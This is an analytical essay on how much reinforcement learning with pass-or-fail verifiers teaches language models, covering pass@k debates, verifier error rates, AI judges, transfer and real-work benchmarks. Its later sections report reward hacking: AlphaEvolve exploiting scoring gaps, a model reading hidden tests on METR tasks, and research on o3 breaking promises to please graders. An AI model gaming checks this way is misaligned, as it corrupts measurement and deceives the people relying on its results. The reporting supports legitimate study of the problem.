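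Noise is another problem. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Averaging over many videos would help if the wind were perfectly random, but the apples change the flow of air around them. That could push them slightly together every time, and averaging would not remove this bias. To measure this kind of attraction in the 18th century, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

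The most serious objection is that many theories fit the same frames. The apple could be falling because masses attract each other, because the ground exerts a constant force, or because the whole scene is inside an accelerating spaceship. Over a fall of two metres, Newton's law and a constant force give positions that differ by only about 0.0002 millimetres. If a webcam shows those two metres in 1,000 rows of pixels, each row covers two millimetres, so the camera can't record the difference. titotal's own pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by software that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

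Yudkowsky claimed only that a reasoner shown video frames of a falling apple would consider general relativity, perhaps ranking it below Newton's theory. That claim is easier to defend, but the frames then contribute little, because a sufficiently inventive reasoner could write down Einstein's equations without seeing any. Using a theory to build something that works, however, requires good evidence that the theory is true.

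Yudkowsky's story illustrates this. After ten years of analysing the first picture, the best minds on Earth still could not choose between two theories of it. The first 128 bits of the second picture were enough to settle the question, and after the third they had to make a major revision to their proposed laws of motion.

### When the right theory is not enough

A reasoner who already had the correct laws of physics would still need to keep observing. The Lorenz equations, a much-simplified model of atmospheric convection, fit on one line each, but their solutions are *chaotic*. A small error in the starting point grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in each *Lyapunov time*. After 30 Lyapunov times, it has grown about 10^13-fold.

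Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the state of this system 30 Lyapunov times ahead from a starting point recorded to ten bits of precision. The model did almost exactly as well as one that wasn't given the starting point. Each Lyapunov time uses up about 1.44 bits of precision, so ten bits last only about seven Lyapunov times. More computation can't restore the lost precision. Doubling the accuracy of the original measurement extends the forecast by only about 0.7 Lyapunov times.

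However, the model did learn which states are common in the long run. When plotted, these states form a shape like a butterfly's wings. The shape is hard to see in the equations, and people discovered it mainly by running simulations. Computation can therefore show what a chaotic system typically does, but people have to keep measuring the system to predict what it will do next.

Observation can also stand in for computation that is infeasible. An observer with limited computing power can't predict the next output of a pseudorandom generator, even though the seed determines it completely. Waiting to see the number is far easier than trying every seed. Measuring how a drug binds to a protein may likewise be easier than calculating it.

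Computation alone therefore can't reveal a fact on which the existing data have no bearing, but it can reveal a great deal about whatever the data already determine. Theory can't show how much useful evidence remains in a particular set of records. For 56 years after Le Verrier's discovery about Mercury, astronomers lacked only the idea that would explain it, Einstein's general relativity. But general relativity also predicted how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and astronomers had to wait for an eclipse to check that.

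## How much a pass-or-fail check teaches a model

Even when existing data are enough to determine an answer, search is a practical way to improve a model only if the model learns enough from each attempt. An attempt, or rollout, can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the verifier returns a single pass or fail at the end. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token.

### Bits from an answer and bits from a check

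Suppose the answer to a question is one token long, and the model assigns probability p to the right token. If the training text supplies the answer, the model can learn up to −log₂ p bits from it, so it can learn more when p is lower.

In reinforcement learning the model has to guess. It passes with probability p, and a pass is worth −log₂ p bits. It fails with probability 1 − p, and a failure is worth −log₂(1 − p) bits. On average, then, it can learn at most

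H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate, p | Bits from the right answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

The top row is for an untrained model that picks from 100,000 tokens at random. Text that reads "the sky is blue" gives it all 16.6 bits about the last word at once. If the model had to guess that word and was told only whether it was right, each wrong guess would rule out just one token, such as "Tuesday".

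If the model's probabilities are accurate, being told the answer teaches it at least as much on average as being told whether its guess was right. The formulas give a higher figure for the check when the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. At 90%, they give 0.47 bits for a pass or fail and 0.15 for the answer. But the figure for the answer covers only the case where the likely answer turns out to be right, while the figure for the check also averages in the cases where it turns out to be wrong.

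The low pass rates matter more than they appear to in the table. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, a model that starts at 1 in 100,000 is below 10% for four-fifths of its training, and in that range each check gives less than half a bit of information.

Real answers are also much longer than one token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that a model gains at most about 16 bits per token early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of the rest. The second figure may be too high, since OpenAI's published losses, which are for code, work out at 1.1 to 1.4 bits. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, so its reward provided less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an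 hour or two, Ord guesses that a rollout needs about a million tokens, again for at most one bit. Pretraining would then provide between 30,000 and three million times as much information per token.

Ord calls these ceilings because a model may not learn everything the signal contains. A verifier that gives partial credit can provide more than one bit, and much of what pretraining teaches is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

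Ord still thinks the gap will show up as a lack of breadth. Reinforcement learning (RL) has produced superhuman specialists, but DeepMind's Atari agents usually got worse at learning one game after training on another, and its Go program couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pretraining, by contrast, taught models about fashion and Ming dynasty politics without anyone planning it. Ord predicts that as companies rely more on RL, models will become very good at the tasks they are trained on but gain fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere.

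Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Some skills did carry over, which is less bleak than Ord predicted, but nobody could have reliably predicted which ones would.

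### What it costs to pick the best attempt

Keeping the best of N attempts can add at most log₂ N bits to what the model would have produced anyway, because that is how many bits it takes to pick one item out of N. The limit is one bit for two attempts and ten bits for 1,024, and each further bit requires doubling the number of attempts. AlphaProof's Olympiad scores followed a similar pattern, rising by about a point with each doubling of computation.

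As in the basic search loop, training between rounds greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. Gaining 20 bits in one round would take about a million attempts, but two rounds of 1,024 would be enough if training could make the best attempt of the first round the model's typical attempt. Training is never that complete, and it uses compute of its own, but even a poor approximation saves many attempts.

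### Why so few bits can go a long way

RL on language models works much better than the few bits it gets per token would suggest. It often takes a model from barely managing a task to doing it reliably in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps. Gains can appear within ten steps, whereas pretraining achieves almost nothing in that many.

The likely explanation is that the few bits RL provides are all about the task, while most of what pretraining teaches has no bearing on whether a proof is correct. For example, nobody can predict how "Bob's favourite colour is" should end without knowing Bob, but the model still adjusts its weights for every such sentence. Training a model to copy its own successful solutions has the same problem. The model gets a correction at every token, which by Ord's measure is thousands of times more information than RL provides, but this tends to work less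 well than RL because most of the corrections concern phrasing.

However, a few bits can only change a model slightly. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. That may be enough to make a model choose a good method more often, but it can't teach a language from scratch, which is why RL works so well on models already trained on most of the web.

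Measurements of trained models support this. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a straight-line extrapolation from the original model predicts the trained one. The error, where zero is a perfect match, was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with RL, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained on worked solutions. At least one of those two was copying a much stronger model, so it had to change more, but the difference is still large.

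Developers can also help a model learn more from each check by keeping its pass rate near one half. Self-play does this automatically, and for problems with fixed answers, developers can raise the difficulty as the model improves.

The standard training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving such problems out of the calculation improved the final result, as did permanently dropping any problem once the model solved it 90% of the time.

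### New skills or better reliability

A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so RL with a pass-or-fail reward should mostly strengthen what the model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after RLVR and measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the paper made similar comparisons on code and on problems with pictures.

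The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

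Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and it's almost certain to solve both if it gets 256 attempts at each. If training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers its rate on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess some answers by luck. To check whether this explained the result, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was properly reasoned. The pattern was the same for code, where guessing isn't a concern because a program has to pass every test.

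They concluded that a model's reasoning after RLVR is bounded by its base model. They contrasted this with *distillation*, in which a model learns to copy a stronger model's solutions. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts each model had.

Some later work supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Losing rare solutions matters for search in particular because, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out, repeated attempts are useful on problems that a model solves only occasionally. A model that can no longer solve them is a worse starting point for search, even if its average score has gone up.

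But counts of individual problems show that RLVR does enable models to solve some problems that the base model failed. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after GRPO, a model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and newly solved 5.4%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked only problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of them became solvable during ordinary training, though the overall pass@256 hid this because the model was losing the ability to solve others. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that interprets images never solved mazes with two turns in 512 attempts, but solved about 10% of them after RL.

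The most convincing example comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which based its puzzles on Manufactoria, an old browser game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen a solution. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles. After 12,800 failures and no successes, its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

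Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, which helped for about 100 steps before stalling with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to pass or fail from that point, the model's pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The model eventually solved every test puzzle.

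It's hard to describe this as making an existing skill more reliable. A pass-or-fail check also wasn't enough to get started, so the researchers had to design partial credit to show the model which failures were nearly right.

### Why the experiments disagree

One proposed explanation is that most experiments stop too early. Many RL runs end after a few hundred steps, and *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) discusses this in arguing that a model's range first shrinks and later expands. The best-known long run is ProRL, which Khatri and colleagues describe. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps, and the model reportedly found solutions that the base model could not.

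Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. When Nguyen and colleagues extended a run on hard mathematics problems from 512 steps to 2,048, the model's pass@k went down. The choice of problems mattered more. The team trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B on easy problems, on hard problems the model could sometimes solve, or on the full set, and gave each copy 128 attempts at three benchmarks.

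| Training (512 steps) | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

The gains from hard problems are only about a point, which could be noise. But on problems the base model had never solved, pass@128 kept rising throughout the longer run. The overall score fell because the model was also forgetting easy problems. This would explain much of the disagreement, since the base model can already solve most familiar mathematics problems and so has a lot to forget and little to gain there, but has almost nothing to forget on unfamiliar puzzles.

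Cheng and colleagues saw both effects in one model. After 200 steps of mathematics training, Qwen3-14B solved fewer problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, than before when it had many attempts. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that it had rarely solved before, its pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They also classified the methods behind its answers to 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at that question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model never used those methods. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of training, coverage can grow or shrink without any new strategy appearing.

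Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that asking whether RL creates new capabilities makes no sense without saying what the base model can already do. She tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit (so 8 becomes 1). She taught small models each operation separately, then used RL to train them on problems that combined the two. Before RL, some models also saw 100 or 300 worked examples of combined problems. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL.

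| Teaching before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

In the first row, both models could carry out each operation perfectly, but neither had solved any test problems before RL. Only Gemma improved. Qu found the reason in the training logs, where Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts and Qwen had solved none. Gemma's few lucky successes were enough for RL to build on. A hundred examples were enough for Qwen to start improving.

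These were toy problems and very small models, but the result fits the others. RL with a pass-or-fail reward can turn a very rare success into a common one, but it can't teach a model that never succeeds. For a model to learn to solve problems it never solves now, developers need to add something, such as partial credit, easier problems or a few worked examples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes that the problems which most need new reasoning give the model no signal.

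I think the argument over "new" skills is partly about words. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it could solve anything, and Yue and colleagues accept this. How far training can raise a low probability matters more. Raising a success rate from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2 is a gain of one bit, and most people would call it better reliability. Raising it from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 is a gain of about 19 bits. No developer could have relied on the model for that task before, so in practice it has a new skill.

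Greater reliability could also let a model solve problems that no one has solved before, even if RL had taught it no new kind of step. If a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish about 0.6% of such proofs without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90%.

A better experiment would track each problem separately and report how many the model learned to solve and how many it could no longer solve, within a stated number of attempts. It would also keep some easy problems in the training mix, to see whether the gains remain once the forgetting stops. The experiments so far have also been limited in scale. The largest model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and most of the later experiments used much smaller models, with far less training than the leading companies can afford.

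### How the gains grow with computation

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public study of what more RL computation buys, using over 400,000 hours of GPU time. They found that the pass rate R on new problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve as computation C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value for their best method, three times C_mid produces 90% of the gain and ten times produces 99%. More computation beyond that adds almost nothing unless something else changes.

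When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with eight billion parameters, the curve correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. This suggests that a fixed method will not keep improving indefinitely with more chips, but the ceiling depends on the method. In one case, just doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL computation.

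Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a simpler rule, under which each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. The two are almost indistinguishable early in training. The researchers fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning tasks than for mathematics.

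The low information content of a check doesn't by itself make these curves flatter. If RL needed 10,000 times as much computation per bit throughout training, it would start far behind pretraining, but each further tenfold increase in computation would help as much as before. The returns get worse if the computation per bit rises during training, which happens when answers get longer. The answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model of R1 that DeepSeek trained by RL directly from a base model, grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. At that rate, total computation grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many steps.

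Returns from RL also depend on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to a billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of reasoning about moves, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored better after RL, and the more RL they did, the more accurately pretraining loss predicted the scores. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster for the same amount of RL computation. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

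This supports Pachocki's view that better base models make everything afterwards work better. But RL did more than bring out abilities the base model already had. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes made the model more confident in a wrong move.

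Shen and colleagues also worked out how best to divide a fixed computing budget between pretraining and RL. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because RL does poorly on a weak model. For solving a puzzle on the first try, the best share for RL rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. When the goal was to solve it at least once in 16 tries, RL added little to the larger models, and more pretraining was often a better use of the computation.

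## How far checkable tasks reach

Most experiments on reinforcement learning assume that an answer that passes the check is right. Lean comes very close to guaranteeing this for proofs, but software tests don't, and nobody has a reliable automatic check for a logo or a marketing plan. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) observes that in a system like AlphaEvolve, knowing something roughly means having built an object that a verifier accepts, so the method covers only fields that have evaluators.

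Search could still improve AI at most valuable work if developers can build good enough checks for that work, or if training on checkable tasks also makes models better at the rest.

### What a small error rate does

Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts at a problem are right. The check accepts every right answer, but it also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts it accepts 1,000 right answers and 990 wrong ones, so half of what it accepts is wrong. In general, if p is the share of attempts that are right and f is the share of wrong answers that the check accepts, then

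share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Attempts that are right | Wrong answers that the check accepts | Right answers accepted, per 100,000 attempts | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10,000 | 900 | 8% |
| 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 9% |

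Making ten times as many attempts doesn't help, because it multiplies wrong acceptances by ten as well as right ones. A check that works well on easy problems can be nearly useless on hard ones, which are the problems people most want to use search for. A check that rejects some right answers but never accepts a wrong one only makes the search take longer.

If a second check had the same error rate as the first and their mistakes were independent, only one wrong answer in 10,000 would get past both, as in the bottom row of the table. But checks often miss the same errors. For example, if neither of two test suites includes a decimal number, a program that mishandles decimals can pass both.

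In training, the damage can build up, because the model learns from whatever the check accepts. If the accepted wrong answers all use the same trick, training makes that trick more common and f rises. If they are unrelated mistakes, the right answers may still have more influence on the model.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the problem on code. They had models write many solutions to short programming exercises from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and checked them with the benchmarks' own tests. They then ran the passing solutions through a much larger set of tests. In one exercise, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

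Weaker models produced more of these false passes. If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs really work, and a strong model's first attempt works 85% of the time, the weak model can't catch up by making more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that many weaker models were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

The researchers also worked out how many attempts were worth making if computation was free but bugs did harm. If a buggy program does four times as much harm as a working one does good, at least 80% of accepted programs have to work to break even. At that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. The models solved the easy exercises almost at once, so later attempts went to the hard ones, where a program that passed was more likely to have a bug. This happened much more gradually for some other models, and the researchers couldn't explain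 why.

These models are now old, and much of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, which someone could improve. But the arithmetic applies to any model and any check that accepts some wrong answers. A more encouraging result for search is that the false passes were also less readable than the correct programs, although no test measured readability. A stricter test may therefore select for code that is better in ways the test doesn't measure.

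### When search finds the gap

In this arithmetic, false passes happen by chance. A search can make them more likely, because it keeps changing a candidate until the score goes up, and exploiting a gap in the check may be easier than solving the problem.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve's mathematical work. Some problems required a function that was positive everywhere, but the scoring code could test it only at a finite set of points. A candidate could score well and still dip below zero between those points. Other candidates exploited mistakes by cheap language models used in the scoring. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on a problem in geometry, warns that an apparently perfect score could come from a weak test suite or a fault in the scoring system.

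Mathematicians can usually catch such errors because they examine the result afterward. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), people designed the scores to reflect the intended mathematics, then had to prove that whatever worked on the test cases also worked in general. The score that best guides a search may also differ from the definition of success. In one problem about arranging cylinders so that they touch, AlphaEvolve did better with a score based on the distances between cylinders than it would have with a count of those touching. Someone must then check exactly whether the cylinders in the final arrangement touch.

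Language models exploit checks too, and this reward hacking can spoil the measurement of progress as well as the training. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. In some tasks the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate is about 11 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours with a very large margin of error if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

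Developers seem able to reduce this cheating. The AI safety start-up Gray Swan tested many models in 25 scenarios with loopholes, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

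But a low rate could mean either that the model has learned to do the task or that it has learned what graders look for. These are hard to tell apart because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

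| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. On 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, the model also followed the grader's preference more often as training went on, though more strongly in some tests than in others. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

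Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow, because working out what the grader rewards raises a model's score in almost every training environment. Adding more varied tasks won't remove it if the grader scores them all correctly. It becomes a problem when a developer uses the model on work with a poor check or none, where doing what a grader would reward is no longer the same as doing the job well.

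### Building checks for other work

Developers can ask one language model to judge another's work, on the assumption that recognising good work is easier than producing it. There is some evidence for this. Educating Silicon points out that Meta used Llama 2 to label text by quality, then built the filters for Llama 3's training data from those labels. Another developer, Reka, reported that its model ranked other models almost exactly as people did.

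Judges do worse on complete pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the original briefs and files, then had people compare the results with the professionals' work. An agent succeeds if its work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The human evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

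The index's makers later tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they adjusted the agent until it passed about 3% of older models' work, as people had. On two newer models, it passed more projects than people did: 17.9% compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

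Even if the judge accepted all the GPT-5.5 work that people accepted, almost two-thirds of what it passed was unacceptable. It must also have accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's bad work, compared with 1% in the earlier example. The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge, like the agents it grades, can't operate professional software well. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it to catch this.

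The same judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. That might be enough for a search that only picks the best of several attempts, although attempts by one model are probably harder to rank than models of very different ability. The judge looks worse as a source of reward, because it became less accurate as the models improved.

Another approach is to use a *rubric*, an expert's list of things a good answer must contain, which a person or a model ticks off. This replaces one difficult judgement with many easy ones, but only if the expert can say in advance what makes the work good. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for individual projects and found them often insufficient, especially for design, because work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards.

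Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon all scored between 61% and 62% on the rubric for AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. Their Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, were 1669, 1800 and 1611. The 189-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini means Opus 5.5 should win about three comparisons in four, a large difference that doesn't appear in the rubric scores.

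A model can also score high on a rubric and still leave a lot to do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors and four other models, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

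Mathematics also needs checks beyond Lean, because mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language. A developer can train a model on proofs that experts have graded, then use the model's grades as a reward. This checker relies on the experts' grades and on errors being easier to spot than to avoid. Stroebl and colleagues class language-model checks of mathematics as imperfect verifiers, alongside software tests. Setlur and colleagues' experiments suggested that a model may also begin to exploit a learned verifier's errors. A checker that wrongly accepts one in 100 bad proofs may be good enough for homework, but not for a research problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts, because it would accept about 100 bad proofs for each correct one.

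A model could instead translate the proof into Lean, which would check the reasoning, but someone would still have to confirm that the translated theorem was the intended one. Mistranslations did little harm in AlphaProof's training, but they would matter a lot to someone who wanted to know whether a particular theorem was true.

Models can also write software tests, or build whole practice environments with tasks and scoring. This could remove much of the human labour from the search route, but the model writing the tests has to understand what the program should do. One method looks for agreement between many generated programs and many generated tests, which works unless both reflect the same misunderstanding. Stroebl and colleagues expected that generated tests might also reject correct programs and widen the gap between passing the tests and working correctly. Because models may cheat,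 as GPT-5.6 Sol did, an environment also has to keep its answers secure, which gets harder as models become better at finding their way around software.

Educating Silicon suggested having simulated agents compete in debates, elections or business and using the results to rank them, without a judge. This would provide endless practice, but a model that learned to win debates against other models might become more persuasive without being right more often.

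### Whether the skill carries over

Developers wouldn't need a check for every kind of work if practice on mathematics and code made models better at everything. This is plausible because breaking a problem into parts and noticing one's own mistakes are useful in most jobs.

The cleanest test of transfer is to train a model on one subject and compare its performance on others before and after. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics made one model better at the planning puzzle BoxNet, but on many other tasks the same problems helped one of their two models and harmed the other. A developer therefore can't count on transfer without testing for it.

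A program can score BoxNet, so this experiment shows skill transferring from one checkable task to another. The dispute is mostly about work that no program can score. A controlled study of transfer to such work would need people to judge a lot of output from both versions of the model.

Early signs suggested that gains on checkable tasks carried over poorly to other tasks. Because o1 improved little at writing, Educating Silicon concluded that developers might have to "brute force our way to AGI", one field at a time.

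More recent models have improved on a much wider range of tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it beat most AI systems built specifically for robots and improved even on tasks it had never explicitly trained for. That looks like transfer, but the comparison isn't controlled. Anthropic may have changed many things between the two models, and some of the new training may have been close to robotics. A simulator can also check whether a robot has completed its task, so robot control is another checkable skill.

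Judgement seems to be improving more slowly. METR described Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2) as "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". But thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* also quotes an assessment in which Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing scientific literature and at computational analysis, yet poor at judging how new an idea was or which technical details mattered. These judgements are hard to reward automatically, partly because sometimes nobody knows which detail mattered until the experiment is over.

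Bad behaviour learned on one task may also carry over to others. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, that had learned to cheat on tests. Changing what these versions believed about the grader shifted their behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. The researchers suggest that learning to cheat may make a model more attentive to graders in general. They also cite earlier work in which models that practised reward hacking behaved worse in unrelated situations.

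### Real projects, judged by people

The Remote Labor Index is the best available measure of progress on work that machines can't yet grade. Its projects include 3D product models, architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29 hours. All but ten are private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

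| System | Share of projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

The index's makers published the first five scores, and Anthropic published the last four. The best result rose from six of 240 projects to about 99 in 13 months. This rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves only where it has a verifier, but it doesn't show that practice on checkable tasks was the cause.

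The agents' setup changed along with the models, so some of the improvement over the 2025 agents probably came from better tools and more computation. For the tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. The agents could see the screen, click, type, and use a powerful graphics chip when a task needed one. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

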